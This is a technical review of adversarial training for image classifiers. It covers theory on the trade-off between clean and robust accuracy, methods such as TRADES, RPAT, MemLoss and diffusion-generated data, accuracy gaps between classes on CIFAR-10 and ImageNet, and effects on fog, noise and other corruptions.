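| Classifier | Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.69 | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| Most robust | 1.39 | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |

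Clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points overall, but by much more on the rare class. The overall loss is also hard to justify, because the robust classifier has better average accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 53% of inputs.

As the weight on the adversarial loss rises, the best boundary moves smoothly from 0.69 to 1.39, unlike the sudden switch in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Sudden changes return with three classes. When the class means are at $-\mu$, 0 and $\mu$, a small change in the settings can be enough to make the most robust classifier stop predicting the middle class.

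Gaussian models also give exact results for regression. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the best combination of ordinary and robust accuracy that any algorithm can reach, regardless of computing power or data. Finite datasets are harder to analyse. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) calculates what common forms of adversarial training achieve, but leaves open the best possible trade-off for a given ratio of examples to features. *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (2024) notes that this analysis also identifies a threshold in that ratio at which two Gaussian classes become "robustly separable".

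### Theory from 2026

Recent work has not settled whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier can take any form. They proved that, for a perturbation limit $\epsilon$, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the most accurate boundary, or within a constant times $\epsilon$ if that boundary is smooth. The loss of clean accuracy therefore vanishes as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

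The result concerns the distance between boundaries, not the error rate, and its constants depend on the data, so it gives no figure for a limit such as 8/255. For finite datasets, the proof needs at least about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values and a limit of 8/255, that is a number with nearly 7,000 digits. Morris and colleagues also describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as covering only linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the data and shrink the limit, while Tsipras and colleagues fix the limit at twice the strength of the weak features.

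*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) considers a simplified transformer with unlimited training data. Adversarial training lowers its clean accuracy by a fixed amount in some Gaussian problems and not at all in others. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise presents the weak-feature trade-off as a property of certain distributions, not of all data.

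### Which explanation fits real networks?

The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they start from different assumptions and explain different losses.

| Source | Main assumption | Loss it explains | What would reduce the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | An attacker can reverse useful weak features, and the strong feature is imperfect | One that every classifier shares | A smaller perturbation limit or a better strong feature |
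| Dobriban and colleagues | Gaussian classes overlap and are not equally common | One that every classifier shares | A smaller limit or more equal classes |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes are more than twice the limit apart | The gap between possible and actual performance | Training that works better on new images |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | The model can represent an accurate and robust solution | One caused by a finite training set | More data |
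| Nakkiran | A robust solution exists but is more complex | One caused by too simple a classifier | A larger or different network |

Measurements by Yang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 help separate these explanations. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of training images when clean and about 93% under PGD-10. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen, and most of the loss appeared on new ones. This suggests that the problem is too little data, or poor use of it, rather than too simple a network. Some of the loss may still be unavoidable, because a large network can memorise training images without finding features that stay reliable under attack.

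## Which training methods reduce the loss of clean accuracy?

Extra training data has reduced the loss of clean accuracy far more than most changes to the training procedure. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added a million computer-generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set, which raised the same network's clean accuracy by 6.6 points and its robust accuracy by 9.0 points. New loss functions and ways of choosing which images to attack have mostly raised clean accuracy by about a point or less, and some lower it. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack.

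### TRADES

The best-known alternative to a mixed batch is TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced. It starts from an identity:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the decision boundary. The large CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and an error of 54.2% under PGD-20, so its boundary error under that attack was about 41.5%.

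TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x'} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's class probabilities for the clean image and for its adversarial version, and $\beta$ sets its weight. A typical update has four steps:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to each image. Without it, the two predictions would be identical and the divergence would have no gradient to follow.
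2. Take 10 PGD steps that increase the divergence, staying within the perturbation limit. This attack doesn't use the label.
3. Classify the clean and altered versions, and compute both terms.
4. Adjust the weights once.

The loss can reduce a network's confidence on clean images. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. With $\beta = 5$, the loss is about 1.24, nearly all of it from the second term. If the clean probability drops to 0.7 and the attacked one stays at 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.46. The network still classifies both images correctly, but the clean image is now closer to the decision boundary.

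The weight $\beta$ is not an adversarial share. Every image enters a TRADES batch in both versions, so the share by count is always 50%. A rough conversion to a share by weight is possible, because a mixed loss with adversarial weight $w$ can be rewritten as

$$L(x) + w\,[L(x') - L(x)].$$

When the network correctly classifies a clean image with near certainty, the divergence in TRADES nearly equals the adversarial loss minus the clean loss, so $\beta$ acts like $w$, the adversarial share of the batch. On such images, $\beta = 0.5$ resembles an equal mixture and $\beta = 1$ resembles pure adversarial training. The usual values of 5 or 6 have no equivalent mixture, because a batch share cannot exceed 1. The conversion fails for images that the network gets wrong, since TRADES then trains it to make the same wrong prediction under attack.

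Wang, Pang and colleagues varied $\beta$ in a network trained with a million generated images.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Over five runs at $\beta = 5$, both accuracies had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points, so the fall in clean accuracy is real, but the differences in robust accuracy above $\beta = 3$ are close to noise. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 1.0 point. By the break-even formula, this increases overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 57% of images.

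Three papers on newer methods also compare TRADES with plain adversarial training on the same data and network. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) used ResNet-18. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used the larger WideResNet-28-10 and tested with A³, an attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack.

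| Study | Plain training, clean | TRADES, clean | Plain training, robust | TRADES, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdi and colleagues | 84.16% | 82.85% | 45.83% | 48.84% |
| Wang and Liu | 82.92% | 79.67% | 46.74% | 47.62% |
| Lee and colleagues | 87.19% | 85.66% | 51.80% | 54.08% |

TRADES was more robust and less accurate on clean images in all three comparisons. The break-even attack rates for switching to it are about 30%, 79% and 40%. At its usual settings, then, TRADES increases robustness but does not avoid the loss of clean accuracy.

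### Asking for steady change

Wang and Liu argue that training pushes a network's outputs for clean and attacked images too close together. They measured how much an attack changed the network's raw class scores, comparing attacked images that fooled it with those that didn't. In an ordinary network tested with random noise, the scores of the misclassified images changed more. In an adversarially trained network under PGD-20, they changed less. Wang and Liu conclude that these misclassified images don't need their outputs matched more closely, and that the network gets them wrong because its decision boundary runs too close to them. The measurement is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since an ambiguous image might have both flat scores and a nearby boundary.

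Their method, RPAT, lets the scores change under attack but asks them to change at a steady rate. It takes a point $\tilde{x}$ on the line from the clean image to the adversarial one, by default halfway. With $z$ for the raw scores and $\lambda$ for a weight, the loss is

$$L(f(x'), y) + \lambda \left\| \frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{0.5} - \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{0.5} \right\|^2,$$

with the squared difference averaged over the classes. If the score for "ship" is 6 on the clean image and 2 on the attacked one, the penalty for that class is zero when the halfway score is 4. If the score stays at 5.8 halfway and then drops, the penalty is about 52. The aim is a smoother approach to the boundary, which should leave training a usable gradient for moving it.

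### Weaker attacks near the boundary

Other methods adjust training for each image. Researchers have disagreed about how to treat images that a network classifies correctly by only a narrow margin. GAIRAT and MAIL, both from 2021, give these images more weight on the grounds that they shape the decision boundary. MMA, from 2020, adapts the perturbation limit to each image so that difficult images receive smaller changes.

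In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), a group that includes both developers of RPAT, tested what such images contribute. They trained ResNet-18 and identified images that it classified correctly but misclassified under an attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit. They then reduced the training attack on those images to 0.8/255 or removed it. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. When they instead weakened the attack on the other images, robustness fell sharply.

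In this mixture, the nearly clean images are chosen by their position rather than at random. In the experiments that varied the share of adversarial images, replacing random adversarial images with clean ones usually reduced robustness, but the images replaced here seem to have contributed little to it.

The finished method, RAAT, adds a second idea. It makes two ordinary variants of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the variants, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ for their adversarial versions, and $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it penalises the difference between

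$$f\big(\lambda x_1' + (1-\lambda)x_2'\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda f(x_1) + (1-\lambda) f(x_2).$$

The network's prediction for a blend of the attacked images should thus equal the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones.

Older results also count against giving more weight to images near the decision boundary. In figures that Wang and Liu collected for a variant of ResNet-18, GAIRAT reached 78.70% clean and 37.70% robust accuracy and MAIL reached 79.50% and 39.60%, while adversarial training with averaged weights reached 83.50% and 49.89%. MMA had the highest clean accuracy, 85.50%, but only 37.20% robust accuracy, so adapting the perturbation limit for each image can also sacrifice too much robustness. The figures come from papers with different training details, but those differences would need to have a very large effect to explain gaps of more than 10 points in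 robust accuracy.

### Reusing old adversarial examples

Adversarial training normally discards each adversarial example after one update. Mahdi and colleagues found in a small two-dimensional problem that a network can then forget: as it adjusted to new examples, it began to misclassify some from the previous pass through the data. MemLoss keeps the earlier version $x''$ of each image and adds a term to the TRADES loss:

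$$\beta'\,\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'')\big)\,\big(1 - p_y(x'')\big).$$

Here $p_y(x'')$ is the probability that the network now assigns to the correct class for the old adversarial example. The last factor shrinks the term when the network is already likely to classify that example correctly, which addresses the problem that old examples become less effective. The first pass has no earlier example to reuse, so the clean image replaces $x''$ and the term is zero. Mahdi and colleagues found that keeping one earlier version worked better than keeping several.

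MemLoss needs no additional attack, but it needs one more pass through the network per image and memory for a copy of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the copy takes about 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value.

### How large are the recent gains?

The table shows the effect of adding each method to an existing one, using ResNet-18. HAT, a 2022 method, is designed to keep the decision boundary from moving further from the training images than robustness requires.

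| Method added | Clean, before | Clean, after | Robust, before | Robust, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAT, to plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 83.20% | 46.74% | 48.00% |
| RPAT, to TRADES | 79.67% | 80.02% | 47.62% | 47.47% |
| RAAT, to plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.94% |
| MemLoss, to TRADES | 82.85% | 83.08% | 48.84% | 49.79% |
| MemLoss, to HAT | 84.35% | 85.51% | 47.41% | 49.24% |

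The methods compared in each row use the same dataset and network, but not the same amount of computation. With a 10-step attack, RPAT raises the number of passes per image from 11 to 13. Attacking two variants of every image, as RAAT does, would roughly double the computation needed for the attack.

Three of the five gains in clean accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs, which Wang, Ye and colleagues report as 0.2 to 0.3 points for plain adversarial training and RAAT. The gains also don't hold in every setting. RPAT lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points when Wang and Liu added it to MART, a method that concentrates on misclassified images. On WideResNet-28-10, RAAT improved clean accuracy by only 0.05 points and robust accuracy by 0.8. Its more robust variant, RAAT++, raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.7.

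Differences between these methods are even harder to establish. The RPAT paper reports 82.63% clean and 51.00% robust accuracy for its strongest version on the ResNet-18 variant. The later paper by Wang, Ye and colleagues reports 82.27% and 50.75% for RPAT, and 82.76% and 51.65% for the new method. The new method's clean accuracy is 0.13 points above the higher of the two RPAT results.

The MemLoss comparison has two weaknesses. Mahdi and colleagues used accuracy under PGD on the test images to choose which checkpoint of each network to report, which slightly inflates all their robust accuracies. They also used a lower trade-off weight for MemLoss combined with HAT (2.0) than for HAT alone (2.5), and a lower weight usually raises clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 the weights were 2.0 and 3.5, which may partly explain the rise in clean accuracy from 55.99% to 59.84%. But robust accuracy rose too,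 which a lower weight alone would not normally achieve.

On the same type of network, AR-AT, the method that discards its clean branch, reached 87.82% accuracy on clean images, higher than any result in the table. This is still well below the 94.52% that Mahdi and colleagues measured for ordinary training.

### Hard images and softer labels

Some training images may do more harm than good in adversarial training. Lee and colleagues ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They then removed either the 10,000 hardest images or the 10,000 easiest.

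| Training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (A³) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Training on the hardest images raises accuracy on clean input but lowers it under attack. Lee and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. An adversarially trained network could learn to classify up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest images correctly under attack when they were in its training set, but almost none when they were left out. It did much better on easy images it had never seen.

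The difficulty of the training images affects accuracy far more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. An ordinary network reached 77.60% clean accuracy when trained on only the 10,000 hardest images and 78.46% when trained on only the 10,000 easiest. With adversarial training, the hardest images gave 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The easiest images gave 61.63% and 39.56%.

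Lee and colleagues model this by adding a third kind of feature, reliable on training images but weak on new ones, to the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues. In their version, hard images contain no strong feature. They prove that adding hard images to the training set then lowers robust accuracy on every kind of test image, while clean accuracy falls on normal images and rises on hard ones. The result depends heavily on the assumption that hard images lack a strong feature, which can't be exactly true of real photographs.

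Removing images also throws away clean accuracy, so Lee and colleagues propose to keep them and soften their labels. Ordinary training asks the network to give the correct class a probability of 1. Their method, DPLS, asks for

$$1 - (1-\lambda)s,$$

where $s$ is the image's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is the target for the hardest image. The other classes share the remainder equally. If $\lambda$ were 0.8, the easiest image would keep a target of 1, an image of middling difficulty would have 0.9, and the hardest 0.8. The network trains normally for 90 passes through the data, while the method records the errors, and then continues with the softened labels.

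DPLS raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged (87.19% and 87.13%). Softening all labels by the same average amount gave a robust accuracy of only 51.99%, so matching the softening to difficulty matters. The data and network were the same, and the extra computation is negligible. With TRADES on CIFAR-100, DPLS raised clean accuracy from 60.78% to 63.32% and robust accuracy from 28.05% to 29.68%.

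On SVHN, accuracy under PGD rose from 52.88% to 76.53%, but accuracy under A³ rose only from 35.20% to 42.01%. The final gap of about 35 points suggests that the softened labels made the network harder for PGD to attack without making it equally robust to stronger attacks.

### Unlabelled and generated images

If too little data causes much of the loss, as Raghunathan and colleagues argue, more images should shrink it. They needn't come with labels. An ordinary classifier can label them first, and adversarial training can then use them like any others. They needn't be photographs either. Wang, Pang and colleagues made theirs with a diffusion model, a program that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 was as follows:

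1. Train the diffusion model on the 50,000 original training images, and use it to generate five million images of chosen classes.
2. Score each image with an ordinary classifier, and keep the 20% in each class that it is most confident about.
3. Fill each training batch with 30% original and 70% generated images.
4. Attack all of them with 10-step PGD, and train with the TRADES loss at $\beta = 5$.

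The paper calls the setting in step 3 an "original-to-generated ratio" of 0.3, but 0.3 is the original images' share of the batch. Generated images are clean until the attack alters them, and TRADES uses both the clean and altered versions of every image, so half the inputs are adversarial regardless of how many images are generated.

Every row in the comparison below uses the same network, WideResNet-28-10, and the same number of updates. The middle column of robust accuracies is for the best checkpoint, chosen on a small set of held-out training images.

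| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network lost 9 points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training, as it overfitted the training set. Adding a million generated images prevented this decline. Adding more than a million helped little, probably because the network was too small or trained too briefly to benefit from them.

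Adding generated images also improved accuracy more than using a larger network. In earlier work without generated images, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million weights had reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. The smaller network, with 36 million weights, was about 6 points better on both measures when trained with a million generated images.

The quality of generated training images affects both clean and robust accuracy. When Wang, Pang and colleagues cut the diffusion model from 20 steps to 5, which made its images far less like the originals, clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 88.92% and robust accuracy from 63.35% to 57.78%, though both remained higher than without generated images. Labeling the images with an ordinary classifier, instead of generating them for a chosen class, lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

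Fixing the number of updates doesn't account for the computation needed to train the diffusion model and run it millions of times, or for the data the diffusion model was trained on. On Tiny ImageNet, a diffusion model trained only on that dataset raised clean accuracy from 51.56% to 53.62% and robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. One trained on the full ImageNet, from which Tiny ImageNet is drawn, raised them to 65.19% and 31.30%. Most of the larger gain presumably came from the extra photographs. A team with a small collection of road-sign images and no similar images to add should therefore expect smaller gains than the CIFAR-10 results suggest.

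### Averaging weights and blending outputs

Two further methods combine networks instead of changing how each one learns. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, and after every update moves it slightly towards the current ones:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \tau\bar{\theta} + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

The finished classifier uses the averaged weights $\bar{\theta}$. Wang, Pang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.995, which averages over roughly the last 200 updates. Lee and colleagues added a form of weight averaging to DPLS on the same data and network, and clean accuracy rose from 86.17% to 87.14% and robust accuracy from 53.98% to 55.91%. Weight averaging requires one more copy of the weights and no further attacks, so it adds the least overhead of the methods that improve both clean and robust accuracy. It works because the averaged weights come from a single training run, whereas Rebuffi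 and colleagues tried to average the weights of separately trained networks.

Separately trained networks can still contribute to a joint prediction. Suppose that a system combines the class probabilities of a standard classifier and a robust one:

$$(1-w)\,p_{\text{standard}} + w\,p_{\text{robust}}.$$

With $w = 0.8$, the blend is always right when the robust classifier scores the correct class more than 0.25 above every other class, whatever the standard classifier predicts. An attacker who completely controls the standard classifier can use it to give a wrong class a lead of at most 0.2 in the blend, while the robust classifier gives the correct class a lead of more than $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$.

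On clean images, the standard classifier can correct the robust classifier's narrow mistakes. If the robust classifier scores a wrong class 0.1 above the right one, and the standard classifier scores the right class 0.98 above the wrong one, the blend scores the right class about 0.12 higher. Blending gains clean accuracy where the robust classifier has low confidence, and risks robustness only where that classifier's lead under attack is small. The trade-off depends on how many attacked images have such a small lead, and TRADES and softened labels both tend to make leads smaller. Blending also requires running two networks on every image.

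### The gap to standard networks

Wang, Pang and colleagues combined most of these methods in their best CIFAR-10 result, training a WideResNet-70-16 with TRADES, weight averaging and 50 million generated images. The network reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy, a record when they published it in 2023, though later networks may well have passed it. The best earlier network trained without outside data reached 88.74% clean and 66.11% robust accuracy.

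The standard WideResNet-28-10 reached 96.15% on clean images, 2.9 points more than the record robust network. This gap slightly understates the loss from robust training because the robust network is much larger. When both networks were WideResNet-28-10, the gap was 11.6 points without generated training images and 5.0 with a million of them. If the standard network has no robust accuracy, the robust WideResNet-28-10 without generated images is the better choice only when more than about 18% of images are attacked. This break-even rate falls to about 7% with the million generated images and 4% for the record network.

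The gap is wider on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the same recipe gave 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy, compared with 80.47% clean accuracy for a standard WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained transformer of Rebuffi and colleagues was 5.8 points less accurate on clean images than its standard counterpart, even with perturbations limited to 4/255.

Setting the CIFAR-10 record also took far more computation than most teams would use to train a classifier. Training ran for the equivalent of 2,000 epochs on the original dataset, with 10 attack steps for each image. This required about 120 times as many passes through the network as 200 epochs of ordinary training, and the network was more than seven times the size of the standard one.

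## Which classes and weather conditions lose the accuracy?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy most on classes that were already hard to classify, often because they resemble another class. Among natural kinds of image damage, fog and low contrast reduce accuracy the most, while accuracy on noisy or pixelated images often improves. Accuracy averaged over all test images doesn't show either pattern.

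An invented example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose that two classifiers each label 1,000 photographs of road signs, 200 from each of five classes, and make these errors:

| Sign | Errors, classifier A | Errors, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 30 |
| Give way | 10 | 14 |
| No entry | 10 | 2 |
| Speed limit 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Speed limit 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

Both classifiers are 95% accurate overall, but A misses 5% of stop signs and B misses 15%. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance with 200 images per class, but it could be with only 60 stop signs, since A would miss 3 and B would miss 9. A class that matters for safety therefore needs many test images.

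### The hardest classes lose most

In an early study, *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with PGD at a limit of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so rarity can't explain the differences between classes. With ordinary training, the network had no robust accuracy in any class. The last column applies the break-even formula to each class separately.

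| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 58% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 33% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 5% |

Cats lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least protection. If all errors count equally, adversarial training is worthwhile for ships once attackers alter about 5% of ship images, but for cats only once they alter more than 58% of cat images. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps between classes with a larger network, on images of house numbers, and with $L_2$ limits on the attacks.

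### Why similar classes suffer

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) concluded that which classes are weak depends mainly on the data. Different networks trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly the same strong and weak classes, and changing the training settings made little difference. Cats and dogs did worst because the networks mistook them for each other, about equally often in each direction. In CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups, a network often confused one kind of person with another but almost never took a person for a reptile.

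Adversarial training probably makes this worse because similar classes differ mainly in details, which an attacker can alter within a small limit. Those details would be the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem. But losing them can't be the whole explanation, because Benz and colleagues found gaps between classes both with a training set of mainly robust features and with one of mainly non-robust features.

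Another explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that the decision boundary moves towards the harder class. Their model has two equally common Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. The table gives an example with means of −2 and +2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. It shows the best single boundary for ordinary accuracy and for robustness to changes of up to 1.

| Boundary | Clean error, compact class | Clean error, spread-out class | Average clean error |
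|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, at −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Most robust, at 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |

The average error rises by 1.6 points, but the harder class loses 6.8 points of accuracy while the easier class gains some. Real networks don't follow this model exactly, since all four CIFAR-10 classes in the earlier table lost clean accuracy.

### A thousand classes

In *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) started with a normally trained ResNet-50 and trained it for 10 more epochs on PGD-10 images from ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 (about 8/255). In a second version, they added an entry to each label that marks the alteration to the image and carries 3% of the label's weight. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of accuracy across classes.

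| Training | Clean accuracy | Spread between classes | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.1% | 15.7 points | 5.9% |
| Adversarial | 67.8% | 17.8 points | 29.7% |
| Adversarial with extended labels | 73.3% | 16.8 points | 67.3% |

For a class one standard deviation below the average, clean accuracy fell from about 63% to 50% with adversarial training. Amerehi and Healy also found a wider spread in accuracy between classes on a relabelled test set that accepts several correct answers, so ambiguous labels don't explain the widening. The extended labels reduced the spread by one point, which they report as a relative improvement of 5.73%.

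The 67.3% needs checking with a stronger attack, because this one may have been unusually weak. The ordinary network kept 5.9% accuracy under PGD-40, whereas Wang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 0.04% under PGD-20 at a similar limit. Changing the labels can also make PGD less effective without a matching gain in robustness, as seems to have happened when Lee and colleagues softened the labels on SVHN.

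### Protecting a weak class

The simplest remedy is to give weak classes more weight in the loss. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowered the others. In an adversarially trained network, this raised the worst class's clean accuracy from roughly 49% to roughly 65%, while the average fell from 78.9% to 75%. The trade-off was much worse under attack, where the most vulnerable class gained about 7 points but average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%.

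Giving extra weight to one class can reduce overall accuracy even more. In a network with ordinary training, Benz and colleagues counted errors on cats 10 times as heavily as other errors. Accuracy on cats rose only from 83.7% to 84.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 90.8%. With a weight of 100, accuracy on cats reached 97.0% but overall accuracy dropped to 60.9%, presumably because the network labelled many other things as cats. Weighting stop signs in a similar way could make a car brake for signs that aren't there.

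*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several later methods that adjust training more finely. CFA sets the attack separately for each class, and DAFA varies loss weights and perturbation limits to shift robustness between similar classes. *FERD* (2025) calls gaps between classes an inevitable result of making a network more robust overall, although the reweighting results show that the size of the gaps can change. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a way to measure these gaps in a trained network without running attacks or retraining it.

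### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Researchers usually study natural damage with CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, copies of the test images with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption at five strengths. The ImageNet results in the table are for ResNet-152 and come from *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020). The CIFAR-10 results are for WideResNet-28-10 and come from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). The robust ImageNet network also has an added denoising layer.

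| Corruption | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 34.3% | 34.4% | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Defocus blur | 45.1% | 22.1% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Glass blur | 32.8% | 31.7% | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Snow | 38.7% | 42.0% | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Fog | 49.1% | 4.6% | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Low contrast | 42.8% | 9.3% | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Pixelation | 50.5% | 54.1% | 73.2% | 85.3% |
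| JPEG compression | 60.5% | 58.0% | 80.1% | 85.4% |
| Average of all corruptions tested | 45.0% | 35.0% | 77.3% | 81.0% |

On CIFAR-10, large gains on noise and some blurs outweigh the losses. On ImageNet, accuracy collapses in fog and low contrast, with few gains elsewhere to offset this. In Amerehi and Healy's 2025 experiment, overall accuracy on ImageNet-C also fell, from 41.9% to 28.6%, or to 33.6% with extended labels.

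The accuracy loss is larger in thicker fog. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.9% to 86.8% in the thinnest fog and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest.

### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad changes in brightness and high frequencies for fine detail. Noise contains far more high-frequency content than a natural image, while fog and low contrast mainly alter low frequencies. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on low frequencies, which helps with noise but reduces accuracy when fog distorts those low frequencies.

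To test this, they added noise of a fixed size at one frequency at a time. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network resisted high-frequency noise much better but was slightly weaker against noise at the lowest frequencies. When they confined the noise to a narrow low-frequency band, the adversarially trained network's error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's.

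Frequency alone does not explain the lost accuracy. If it did, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should help in fog, but when Yin and colleagues tried this, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because natural images carry more of their content at low frequencies.

Training on more varied images worked better. AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of ordinary image transformations, averaged 86.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and reached 94.6% in fog, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes.

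### Smaller limits and clean images in the batch

The usual limit of 8/255 is too large for the best results on corrupted images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different limits. Average accuracy on corrupted images was about 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a limit of 1/255 and 73.8% with 8/255. They did slightly better with $L_2$ limits:

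| Corruption | Ordinary | $L_2$ limit 0.01 | $L_2$ limit 0.1 | $L_2$ limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Low contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% |
| Average of 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% |

An $L_2$ limit of 0.1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than half a brightness unit, but training with it lowered accuracy in fog by 11 points. AdvProp, which discards its adversarial branch, kept 88.2% accuracy in fog in the same experiments. The overall benefit of small limits nearly disappeared on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the best $L_2$ limit raised average accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

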